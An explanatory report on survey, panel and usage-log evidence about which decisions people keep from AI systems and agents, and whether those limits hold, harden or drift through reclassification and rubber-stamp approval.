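# How stable are the limits people set on delegating decisions to AI?

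## What it means to keep a decision from AI, and how the limit can move

Many people who use artificial intelligence (AI) say that humans should still make some decisions, such as diagnosing a patient, releasing a prisoner, or choosing how to support someone in distress. The spread of AI agents has made the stability of those limits a practical question. Agents are programs that can carry out a task with many steps for a person, such as finding, booking and paying for a flight. Researchers study the limits through surveys, experiments and records of use, and they disagree about how firm the limits are.

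*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a survey report, begins with an invented user called Maya. Her agent has rebooked a cheaper flight for her sister's wedding, and she approves with a tap. When the same agent offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication schedule based on last night's readings, she hesitates. Rebooking the flight is delegation, which means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision rather than asking it for information or advice. If Maya refuses the second offer, her medication schedule is a reserved decision, one that a person says a human should make and AI should not. That human is often the person herself, but Maya could equally mean her doctor.

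### Information, advice, execution and final say

Maya's refusal need not cover everything to do with her tablets. The agent could provide information by collecting her readings and reporting that her pressure was high overnight, or give advice by suggesting an evening dose. Changing the schedule itself would be execution. The final say is separate from all three, and means the authority to approve, change or reject what AI proposes before it takes effect. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division in engineering between gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and treated each as something a designer could automate. A person can keep the final say even when a machine does all four, if the machine has to wait for approval before it carries out the action.

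Users seem to care a good deal about whether an AI only advises or also acts. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide freedom to advise and do low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. They objected more to unauthorised action than to incorrect output. Similarly, a bad suggestion about the tablets might bother Maya less than a good change she never approved.

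*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses "delegation" to mean the transfer of authority to execute a task, while the definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability. The narrower sense is better for tracking limits because people can easily transfer authority without transferring responsibility. Maya can hand over the rebooking and still have to explain to her sister why she landed a day late.

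Survey researchers often reduce all this to a four-level scale. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, applied one to 100 tasks, and Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed the Swiss public with a similar scale.

| Level of control | Who decides | Maya's medication schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | A person, with no AI involved | Maya and her doctor set the times without the agent |
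| Human with AI help | A person, after advice from AI | The agent suggests an evening dose and Maya decides |
| AI with possible human intervention | AI, while a person can step in | The agent moves the dose and Maya can overrule it |
| AI alone | AI, with no human involved | The agent moves the dose and Maya follows the reminder |

The meaning of the third level depends on its wording. In the Swiss wording, a human should always check the AI's decision and intervene if necessary. In Lubars and Tan's version, the AI does the task and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", without specifying who judges when that is. Someone who picks this level would therefore keep a check on every decision under the Swiss wording, but perhaps on very few under Lubars and Tan's.

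Wheeler and colleagues object more broadly to putting everything on a single scale. They would separately measure how much of the task the AI performs (execution), how involved the person stays (collaboration), how far the AI directs the work (leadership) and who can approve or override (authority). With the flight, Maya gives up nearly all the execution but keeps the authority, a combination that no single level describes very well.

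### Reasons for refusing

Two people can refuse to delegate the same task to AI for different reasons, and the reason affects whether better AI would change their minds. Lubars and Tan separate what AI is able to do from what people want it to do. Their example is an aspiring writer, who is unlikely to get the same satisfaction from handing the writing over, however good the machine's text. Simon Friis and James Riley used a related distinction in a survey of American adults, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises. A performance-based refusal rests on doubt about how well AI does the task, so better AI should remove it. A principle-based refusal stands even if AI does the task better than a person. To tell them apart, Friis and Riley asked people to rate occupations given current AI, and then again while imagining an AI that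 outperforms humans at lower cost.

Maya may have refused to hand over her medication schedule to an AI agent because she doubted its performance, or on the principle that she should decide what goes into her body. If her reason was performance, she would accept an agent with a better record than her doctor, but if it was principle, she would still refuse. She may not know which it was until such an agent exists, and her answer about an imagined one only predicts her own behaviour.

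Psychologists also use the term "algorithm aversion" when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm is at least as accurate. The term applies whatever the reason for the preference. A person may object to using the algorithm on principle, or may wrongly believe that it is worse.

### Three ways a limit can move

Maya's stated limit is what she says AI may not do or decide, whether she tells a survey researcher or instructs her assistant. Her revealed limit is the one implied by what she actually lets AI do. The two match on the morning she refuses, but they can differ later, sometimes without her having reconsidered.

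She might change her mind. After a year of sensible suggestions, she decides that the agent can manage the schedule and tells it so. Both limits move together, and she will tell anyone who asks that they have changed.

She might instead keep the rule but reclassify the case. She still says medical decisions are hers, but she considers moving a tablet by an hour because of a late dinner to be scheduling. The next month, she considers skipping a dose before a long flight to be scheduling too. If a researcher asks whether AI should make medical decisions for her, she will still truthfully answer no, although she now counts fewer decisions as medical.

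Maya may instead keep only a nominal final say, which a person formally holds but exercises without real review. The agent proposes each change and she presses a button to approve it, as she did for the flight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a level at which the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only on failures, high-risk steps and actions that need consent. It lists how to prevent disengagement and meaningless approvals as an open question.

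Lawyers have had to draw the line between real and nominal review, because data protection law treats a decision differently when no human meaningfully takes part in it. In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a human reviews the decision before it applies and has discretion to alter it, or merely applies what the system decided. UK legislation now uses the phrase "no meaningful human involvement", and the ICO's *meaningful human involvement* contrasts meaningful involvement with a rubber stamp. Maya's button gives her the discretion, but an observer who sees only the button cannot tell whether she reviews anything.

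A revealed limit drifts when it moves without the person deciding to move it. Drift usually happens through reclassifying or rubber-stamping, though neither is necessarily drift. Maya could deliberately decide, for example, that small shifts in timing are not worth her attention. A change of mind is never drift, because it is a decision to move the limit.

### What each kind of study can show

A single survey records the limits people state on one date. IZA World of Labor's *The need for and use of panel data* points out that this can't show whether those limits are stable, and that asking people what they used to think doesn't solve the problem well because memory distorts their answers. Survey questions are also usually hypothetical. Wheeler and colleagues warn that preferences may change once people experience real errors, benefits and costs, and Baumann and colleagues add that respondents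 may give the answer they think sounds respectable.

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask different people the same questions at different dates, as Baumann and colleagues did with two samples of about 1,500 people some 17 months apart. The design is good at detecting a shift in a whole population, including people who have newly joined it. But it measures only what Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, call net change, the movement in the total. It can't show which individuals moved, so it can't measure gross change, which counts everyone who moved in either direction.

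The gap between the two can be large. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether AI may change their medication schedule, and 60 refuse. A year later they ask again, and 60 refuse. It looks as though nothing happened. But suppose also that the researchers went back to the same 100 people and could fill in the whole table:

| | Refuse in second survey | Accept in second survey | Total in first survey |
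|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in first survey | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Accepted in first survey | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total in second survey | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Twenty of the 60 original refusers, a third, have dropped the limit, and 20 of the 40 accepters have adopted it. The net change is zero, but the gross change is 40 people. The totals alone don't show how many people changed. The number of refusers would also be 60 both times if nobody had changed, or if as many as 80 people had, with 40 refusers and all 40 accepters switching positions.

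The encyclopedia entry *Panel Studies* reproduces a real example of this from Elmira, New York, where researchers asked 760 people in August and again in October 1948 how they meant to vote for president. The number supporting the Democrats fell only from 184 to 180, but 33 of the original 184 no longer meant to vote Democratic, and 29 other people now did.

Filling in such a table requires a panel study, which questions the same people several times and can track several things at once in each person. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year, during which their self-assessed dependence on AI rose while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. Dependence was still self-reported, however, so a panel study does not by itself measure revealed limits rather than stated ones. Some apparent changes will also come from people who never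 had a settled view and happened to answer differently from one round to the next.

Panels can also mislead, because the people who drop out may be the ones with the firmest limits. In *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a series of yearly interviews about AI in museums, the group shrank from 23 to 19, and one of those who withdrew had been among the most resistant participants at the start. If 10 of the 60 refusers in the example above dropped out and nobody changed their mind, refusal would fall from 60% to about 56%, which would look like softening. Repeated questioning can also change people, who may start to notice their own use of AI or rehearse a story of personal growth for the interviewer.

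None of these designs can show what caused a change, because that requires researchers to control something. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to a month of daily AI use and asked them before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal conversations, but barely moved among those assigned non-personal topics, from 20.2% to 19.0%. This comparison makes it hard to attribute the rise to the passing of a month or to AI use of any kind. However, the outcome is again a stated choice.

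*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model's choices affected what participants earned. Participants conveyed their preferences to the AI better through choices than through written instructions, and many could not tell which method served them better. This makes any gap between stated and revealed limits harder to interpret. When Maya's behaviour departs from her rule, she may have been careless, or the rule may have poorly described what she wanted all along. The weakness of such experiments is the small size of the stakes, since researchers can put a modest payment at stake far more easily than a patient's blood pressure.

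Usage records come closest to showing the limits people set in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so the rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that people are giving up the final say. Anthropic reads the pattern as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Logs can also separate kinds of decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude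 made about 80% of those about how to do it.

Usage logs record only the tasks people handed over, so they can't show a decision that people have consistently kept from AI. They also don't record people's reasons. Default settings affect the logs too. Claude Code starts by requiring manual approval of every action, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit a preference they had from the first day. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since anyone who stopped earlier is excluded.

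### Four views of what happens to the limits

Some expect limits to hold or even harden as AI spreads and people see more of it. Others expect them to fall once AI proves better at the task, because they think most refusals come from doubts about its performance. Still others expect convenience and habit to wear limits away without anyone choosing to give them up. And some think people drop their limits when a choice is painful, to avoid responsibility for it.

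## Which decisions people say they keep for themselves

The widest comparison of where people set these limits across everyday life comes from Wheeler and colleagues, who invented Maya. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had already used AI, recruiting some through their own networks and others through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They wrote 45 short scenarios, five in each of nine domains, and showed every participant one randomly chosen scenario per domain, which produced 2,601 ratings.

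For each task, participants said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it. They chose "none" in 16.0% of ratings and "the entire amount" in 15.0%, so most answers fell in between. Because these are shares of ratings rather than of people, someone who keeps one task and hands over the other eight adds only one "none" to the count.

### Everyday tasks and money

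The domains differed a great deal, as three of them show:

| Domain | AI should do none of it | AI should do all of it | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% | 2.07 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% | 1.51 |

Communication came close to travel and had the highest share of complete handovers, at 25.3%. Learning had the lowest share of refusals, at 9.7%. Workplace tasks, physical health and creative work all averaged just under 2. Mental health differed from all the other areas, and people were also least willing to pay for automation there. In 43.9% of ratings they would pay nothing for a one-off automated service, compared with 28.8% overall.

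The five physical health scenarios included planning workouts and tracking steps as well as finding possible explanations for symptoms, which may explain why the domain's average, 1.95, looks high for one that people supposedly guard. The scenarios averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, too few for Wheeler and colleagues to compare individual tasks with much confidence.

Personal finance has the second-highest share of refusals and the third-highest share of complete handovers, which may be because people's willingness to delegate varies by financial task. In a survey of 2,000 UK adults by Attest, a consumer research company, 41% said they would let an AI assistant cancel unused subscriptions without asking each time, and 36% would let it negotiate a refund or dispute a charge (Ingham, 2026, *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks*). Only 17% would let it move their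 savings to get a better rate, 12% would let it choose between paying upfront and using credit, and 10% would let it buy and sell investments. The harm a mistake could do may also matter, since a wrongly cancelled subscription is usually a smaller problem than a bad investment. Saving money can't be the whole explanation, because moving savings to a better rate would do that too.

The three-quarters in Ingham's headline is the share who would hand over at least one financial task, and no task she lists reached half. Even fewer people have tried delegating such tasks. In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 10% of respondents had used an AI agent to buy something for them.

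### How many people ask for the final say

Wheeler and colleagues interpret their results as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI carries out much of a task while a person keeps some involvement, oversight or the final say. They base this partly on answers to an open question about how people would like the AI to perform the task. Some answers fit this reading very well. One participant, considering changes to health routines, wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

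Such answers were uncommon, though. About 190 of the 2,156 codable answers (8.8%) explicitly kept review, approval, override or the final decision for a person. By comparison, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and 25.6% asked for both. So people often wanted to share the work, but few explicitly asked to keep the final say.

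The 8.8% probably understates how many people care about approval, because the question didn't mention it, and someone who assumes that an agent will check before spending money has no reason to write that down. People who wanted AI to do none of the task, and so kept every decision for themselves, never saw the question.

More people choose to approve an AI's actions when a pollster offers that option. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Censuswide poll of 2,000 UK adults. In the poll, 27% preferred an AI that prepares actions and waits for approval, 23% would let it do routine tasks but require permission for more important steps, and 34% would give it no control. The poll asked about control over a person's life rather than over one task, so prompting doesn't fully explain the difference from 8.8%. Bounded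 autonomy still seems a reasonable guess about what many people want, though the open answers support it only weakly.

### Decisions about other people

Most of the everyday scenarios concern the participant's own affairs, but people set much tighter limits when an institution would use AI to judge someone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July and August 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI at all.

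The survey distinguishes letting AI assist from letting it decide, and this distinction matters more than the topic. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, more than three times the share who would let it decide. For parole, 26% would let AI assist but not decide. The eight-point difference fits the idea that people become stricter as the stakes rise, since a rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, unlike a prisoner denied parole. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a similar preference for human review in medicine.

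The human who keeps these decisions is a manager, a loan officer or a parole board, and respondents may well be imagining themselves as the applicant. About three-quarters of respondents wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people. Wheeler and colleagues included a hiring scenario but described it from the employer's side, as reviewing applicants and organising candidates.

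The samples also differ. Wheeler and colleagues included only people with AI experience, and 61.9% of them had a positive attitude to AI. The Rutgers researchers set quotas and weighted their sample to match the US population, and 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool. But they recruited from an online panel rather than drawing a random sample, so people who avoid technology may be under-represented. Because of these differences, the gap between the 16% who chose "none" in one survey and the roughly 50% who wanted no AI in the other cannot be attributed entirely to the kind of decision.

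### Doctors, teachers, advisers and companions

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. On average across the countries, 75.7% would use an AI companion, 60.6% would use AI as a mental-health adviser, 49.8% would let it teach their child and 45.3% would let it diagnose them. The order held up under several statistical methods. The answers date from July and August 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current opinion.

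Mental health ranks second in the international survey but last in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. The surveys asked different questions, which explains much of the conflict. The international survey asked whether people would use a service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge". Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people would hand over, and the tasks included journaling and finding ways to cope with stress. Even so, participants wanted AI to do at least a little in 68.2% of their mental-health ratings. When people who were open to AI described what they wanted from it for emotional distress, 91.9% of their answers were requests for help or collaboration. People seem fairly willing to talk to AI about their feelings but much less willing to hand over the work of dealing with them.

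The order of the four roles may also partly reflect wording. The two most popular items begin "I would use", and the two least popular begin "I would let", which sounds more like giving up control. The companion item referred to support "in day-to-day tasks", which could describe either a calendar assistant or a friend. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that this vagueness may have inflated the figure. The vagueness may also explain why loneliness made almost no difference to whether people wanted a companion.

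Answers varied as much between countries as between roles. Willingness to accept an AI diagnosis ranged from 25.6% to 71.3% across countries. After the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information, anxiety, loneliness, optimism and life satisfaction, the highest and lowest countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart, with Egypt near the top and France near the bottom. Findings from American and British surveys therefore may not apply elsewhere. The researchers suggest that trust in institutions, shortages of doctors and teachers, and national enthusiasm for technology may explain the differences, but they didn't test those explanations.

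Within countries, people who would give AI one role tended to accept it in the others, which suggests that a general willingness to delegate influences their judgements about particular roles. Women were less willing than men to accept AI in all four roles, by 14.5 points for the doctor and 4.3 for the companion.

### Work tasks

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) had earlier mapped paid work in a similar way. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. Before rating a task, they had to consider whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. Even then, the average rating favoured automation for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 6% of tasks met strong rejection, averaging 2 or less on a five-point scale.

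Workers in arts, design and media were the exception, favouring automation for just 17.1% of their tasks. Several of them welcomed AI for repetitive work or research but wanted to keep the creative part for themselves. One said, "I would never use AI to like replace artists," but would consider using it for project management.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task required. On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary. The researchers had asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so a worker could choose a high level because she wants to stay in charge or because she expects the AI to get stuck without her. They nevertheless treat the gap as a desire for more human agency. Wheeler and colleagues used nearly the same wording and also called the result desired collaboration.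 In both studies, some of the apparent wish for control may be doubt about the AI.

### Relationships and faith

Research on relationships covers people's worries more than the limits they set. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll of US adults in which 69% said AI would weaken bonds between people. When asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, and 36% that it will help us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine ones. These are predictions about society, and someone can hold them and still let an agent answer her messages. Wheeler and colleagues found the most complete handovers in communication.

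People's willingness to let AI write for them probably depends on who receives the message, such as a landlord or a sister. The communication scenarios were mostly practical, such as booking appointments, translating and dealing with customer service. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people about AI acting for them in 20 kinds of social relationship. Acceptance was lowest in intimate and personal relationships, though the study is small and predates most current agents.

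Survey results on religion are even more mixed. *Barna Survey Finds Nearly Half of Practicing Christians Trust AI* (Christianity Daily, 2026) reports that 48% of practising Christians surveyed by the Barna Group trust AI to help them grow spiritually, although many Christians and pastors worry about its effect on spiritual authority. *Americans split on pastors using AI* (Foley, 2026) reports that Americans in general are mostly wary of AI in matters of faith and divided over whether pastors should use it to prepare sermons. People can also trust AI to help them without giving it any authority, much as a believer might consult a commentary without treating it as scripture.

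Voting is missing from both the 45 everyday scenarios and the five decisions that Rutgers lists, even though it is a personal choice that also affects everyone else.

### The reasons people give

Wheeler and colleagues offered a list of reasons to anyone who wanted AI to do none or only a little of a task. They don't report how often people chose each one, but the list is useful for seeing which refusals better AI might remove:

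| Reason for refusing | Would more capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| A mistake would be too serious | Probably, if mistakes became rare enough |
| I want more human judgement or oversight | Only if the oversight is there to catch errors |
| The task needs human understanding or empathy | Only if the person would accept these from a machine |
| The task feels too personal | No |
| I enjoy doing it myself | No |
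| I worry about my data, or don't want to share it | No, since this depends on who gets the data |
| Automation would bring little benefit | Possibly, if the benefit grew |

Shao and colleagues do give counts, from spoken answers to a question about how workers imagined using AI. Of the workers, 28.0% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Among those, 45.0% doubted the AI's accuracy or reliability, 23.0% feared losing their job and 16.3% thought AI lacked human qualities. Doubt about accuracy or reliability was the most common complaint, but only about 13% of all the workers raised it. The question didn't ask for objections, so these figures, like the 8.8% who asked for oversight, cover only what workers happened to mention.

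In Wheeler and colleagues' statistical model, trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for AI to take a leading role, had already used it for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. The result for earlier use is hard to interpret, because using AI may loosen people's limits, or people with looser limits may be the first to try it.

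More surprisingly, how much a task affected participants' own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about, made no detectable difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the strict limits on parole and investments, or show that stakes and other people's interests are irrelevant, because the model compares tasks within the same domain and holds trust constant. If people trust AI less because a task is important, that effect appears in the model as an effect of trust.

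Privacy made no detectable difference in the model either. But King's College London reports that 42% of 2,055 UK adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limit their AI use, largely because of privacy and security. Here too, worry about privacy could reduce trust, so that the model counts its effect as part of the effect of trust. The two surveys also measure different things, since a person might use AI less often to protect her data but still hand over a whole task when she does use it.

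Personal meaning has more consistent support. It appears in people's fear of a less fulfilling life and in artists' reluctance, and Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. The evidence on empathy is mixed. The workers in that study associated interpersonal communication with the tasks that most needed a human, and mental health had the most refusals of any everyday domain. Yet most people in the 35-country survey would talk to a chatbot about a minor problem. The need for empathy seems to limit how much of a task people hand over more than whether they use AI for it at all.

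These surveys may measure accountability less well than any other reason for keeping a decision. Yankouskaya and colleagues use it to explain why people are reluctant to accept AI doctors, but they didn't ask participants about it. In the UK poll, 14% worried that using AI could get them into legal trouble. TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’* reports that people were unwilling to accept responsibility if their agent broke the law, and that many would blame its designer. None of the reasons that Wheeler and colleagues offered was about who would answer for a mistake. A participant who refused because she wanted to be able to hold a person responsible would have had to choose "human judgement or oversight" or write her reason under "other".

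## The view that limits hold or harden as AI spreads

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, surveys that repeat their questions about serious decisions, such as a diagnosis or a loan, have mostly found people as wary of AI as before, or warier. Meanwhile, more people have used it. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) describes polling in which the share of US adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. This suggests that familiarity has not worn down people's limits. On this view, what people learn as AI spreads gives them reasons not to delegate some decisions to it, even if they use it no less. Someone can ask a chatbot about recipes and tax every day while becoming firmer about who decides on her treatment.

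### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The best-timed evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. Both times they asked about seven decisions: detecting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a therapy and releasing a prisoner.

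Averaged over the seven, the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. Answers about who should decide moved in the same direction:

| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Only a human | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI, with a human always checking | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
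| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

Support for keeping AI out altogether grew by more than seven points, and support for letting AI decide under human supervision fell the most. Two-thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI.

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios according to the caption of the paper's opening chart, but in five according to the results section, and neither lists them. The results for separate groups suggest most clearly that loans and the two medical decisions were among them. Men's acceptance fell significantly only for loans, while women's fell in five scenarios. French speakers became significantly less accepting of AI in both diagnosis and stopping therapy. The share answering "definitely acceptable" fell in every scenario, including fake news detection, where acceptance of AI was comparatively high.

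Diagnosis shows how unevenly the groups moved. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable):

| Group | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 | −0.42 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 | −0.13 |
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 | −0.28 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 | −0.05 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 | −0.25 |
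| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 | −0.14 |

The largest shift concerned stopping a therapy. The share of French speakers who wanted only humans to decide rose from 30.2% to 56.5%, compared with a rise from 28.4% to 31.6% among German speakers. French speakers are a minority in Switzerland, so the estimate for them is less precise, but only a very large error would remove a difference of that size.

Baumann and colleagues weighted both samples to match the Swiss population by age, gender, language region, education and political orientation, so it's unlikely that they simply reached a more sceptical mix of people the second time. But they questioned different people each time, so the results can't show how many individuals changed their minds, and individual limits could still be quite fragile even if limits hardened across the population as a whole.

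By mid-2023, 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT, but 55% had never tried it and only 15% used it regularly. The Swiss results therefore show limits hardening as people heard about AI, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens when people use it.

Later Swiss research suggests that regular use doesn't make people enthusiastic about AI in general either. According to mediachange.ch's *Generative AI is Taking Over Everyday Life in Switzerland*, 71% of regular users believe AI helps them complete tasks more efficiently, but only 35% believe it will improve life overall. Neither figure measures what people would let AI decide, however. The same research also found that AI plays an important role in health decisions for 28% of those aged 14 to 19.

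### American patients between 2022 and 2026

Pew Research Center has tracked American attitudes to AI in healthcare over a longer period. Its *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) is based on a December 2022 survey of 11,004 adults. Pasquini reports that Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, after AI had become an ordinary product, and again found 60% uncomfortable.

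The share who were comfortable appears to have fallen from 39% in 2022, according to the news site IT-Online, to 30% in 2026, but the answers aren't directly comparable. The *Appendix* (Pasquini, 2026) shows that 10% of respondents in 2026 said they were not sure. The two shares from 2022 add up to 99%, so almost no one could have given that answer then.

If the unsure respondents in 2026 had been made to choose and had all chosen comfort, 60% would have been uncomfortable and 40% comfortable, practically the same as in 2022. If they had all chosen discomfort, 70% would have been uncomfortable. The survey is therefore compatible with anything from no change to a ten-point rise in discomfort.

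The wording changed too. In 2022 Pew asked how people would feel if their provider "relied on" AI for things like diagnosing disease and recommending treatments, and in 2026 it asked how they would feel if their doctor "used" AI for such things. "Used" sounds milder, since a doctor can use a tool without relying on it. Both changes should, if anything, have lowered the share who said they were uncomfortable, so they are unlikely to hide a drop in discomfort. Pew's results are good evidence that discomfort held up but only weak evidence that it grew. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* reports a clearer change in an Ohio State University poll, in which openness to AI in people's own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026.

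Discomfort is also a loose measure of a limit, because people accept many medical procedures that make them uncomfortable. Pew's 2026 questions about eight separate tasks measure limits better. Only 12% wanted AI to have no part in translating for patients, and 26% would let it translate without human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted no AI and 5% would let it decide alone. About half or more would let AI analyse or explain scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the result. These figures are from June 2026, when researchers were already debating whether AI could do better than doctors, and they don't show whether people's limits had changed.

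Some resistance to AI may be about who chooses to use it. Pew Research Center found that 63% of adults wanted more say over the use of AI in their healthcare, and 53% thought they had little or none. A patient might object to a system that her insurer imposes but accept the same system if she could turn it down.

Age groups have also moved in opposite directions while the total has held steady, at least in what they expect AI to do for patients. In 2022, 38% of adults thought AI would lead to better health outcomes and 33% thought it would lead to worse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *60% of Americans uncomfortable with AI in medical care*. In 2026 the figures were 37% and 36%. But among adults under 30, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while among those 65 and over, the share expecting better outcomes rose eight points to 42%.

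These predictions are about health rather than limits on delegation, though the two seem related. In 2026, 68% of under-30s were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 57% of the oldest group. If limits softened mainly through familiarity, it would be odd for young adults to be the most uncomfortable.

Roughly three in ten people under 30 in 2026 were still children during the first survey in 2022. If the rest of the group stayed at 29%, more than four in five of these newcomers would have to expect worse outcomes to account for the whole rise in pessimism. It is more likely that some young adults changed their minds.

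### A panel that followed the same people

Only a panel study can show directly whether individuals' limits harden. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, ran one with American participants. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* covers six rounds, two months apart, from September 2024 to July 2025. The first round had 1,007 participants and the last had 434.

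According to the institute's *Database API Reference*, participants in every round rated ten statements about AI making decisions, including one about letting it make most of theirs. Three of the statements were about trusting AI with important medical, financial or legal decisions "in case I cannot" make them. These three measure whether people would accept AI as a substitute in an emergency, and someone could accept that but still refuse to delegate the same decisions on an ordinary day. Participants also said how comfortable they were delegating different types of task, and how much AI assistance they wanted with writing.

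A summary on the site of the podcast network WRKdefined appears to describe this panel. According to the summary, people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Their willingness to delegate fell markedly for personal tasks but stayed fairly stable for professional writing. If the summary is accurate, it is the best evidence for this view, because the same people would have become more restrictive over ten months while AI was spreading.

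But the summary gives no figures, and it isn't the researchers' own report. The institute has released its data, but the documentation contains no average answers and describes several analyses as still in progress. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference abstract by Ehrhardt, one of the researchers, sets out the questions and statistical tests but gives no results. The decline is plausible, but it should carry little weight until the researchers publish figures.

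Those numbers need careful handling because 57% of the original participants were missing from the last round. Dropout doesn't fully explain the gap, because the researchers also changed whom they invited. Through the third round, they invited only people who had taken part in the previous one. From the fourth, they invited everyone from the first round again, as the institute's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project* explains, partly because many non-users remained non-users and they wanted to capture more current use. The average could therefore move between the third and fourth rounds because people returned, even if no one changed their mind.

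Ehrhardt's planned analysis would reduce this problem by comparing each person's answers with their own average. Ehrhardt also plans to test whether bad experiences lower trust more than good ones raise it, and whether people who say they intend to delegate later do so. The last test would connect stated limits to behaviour, although the panel relies on people's own reports of how many tasks they have completed entirely with AI. The analysis can't show what happened to people who left the panel for good.

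A second panel, described in *AlgoSoc Longitudinal Effects panel* (De León, Wan and colleagues, 2024), could eventually provide a check. The six-round study examines how citizens experience AI and automated decisions, and had 3,921 participants in its first round.

### Why limits might harden

The WRKdefined summary attributes the decline to "a calibration process rather than simple habituation". New users have to guess how good AI is, then adjust what they delegate as they see what it gets wrong. A well-calibrated user might therefore delegate more of some tasks and less of others. The difference between professional and personal tasks partly fits this account.

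AI's mistakes are a weaker explanation for refusals when the task is something like a condolence card, which was one of the panel's writing tasks. A chatbot probably doesn't make more mistakes in a condolence card than in a work email. Someone who sends a card written by a chatbot might think it was well written and still feel that she shouldn't have sent it. She would have learned about her own values rather than about AI's accuracy. This affects how long her limit will last, because better AI should undo a refusal based on performance but not one based on principle.

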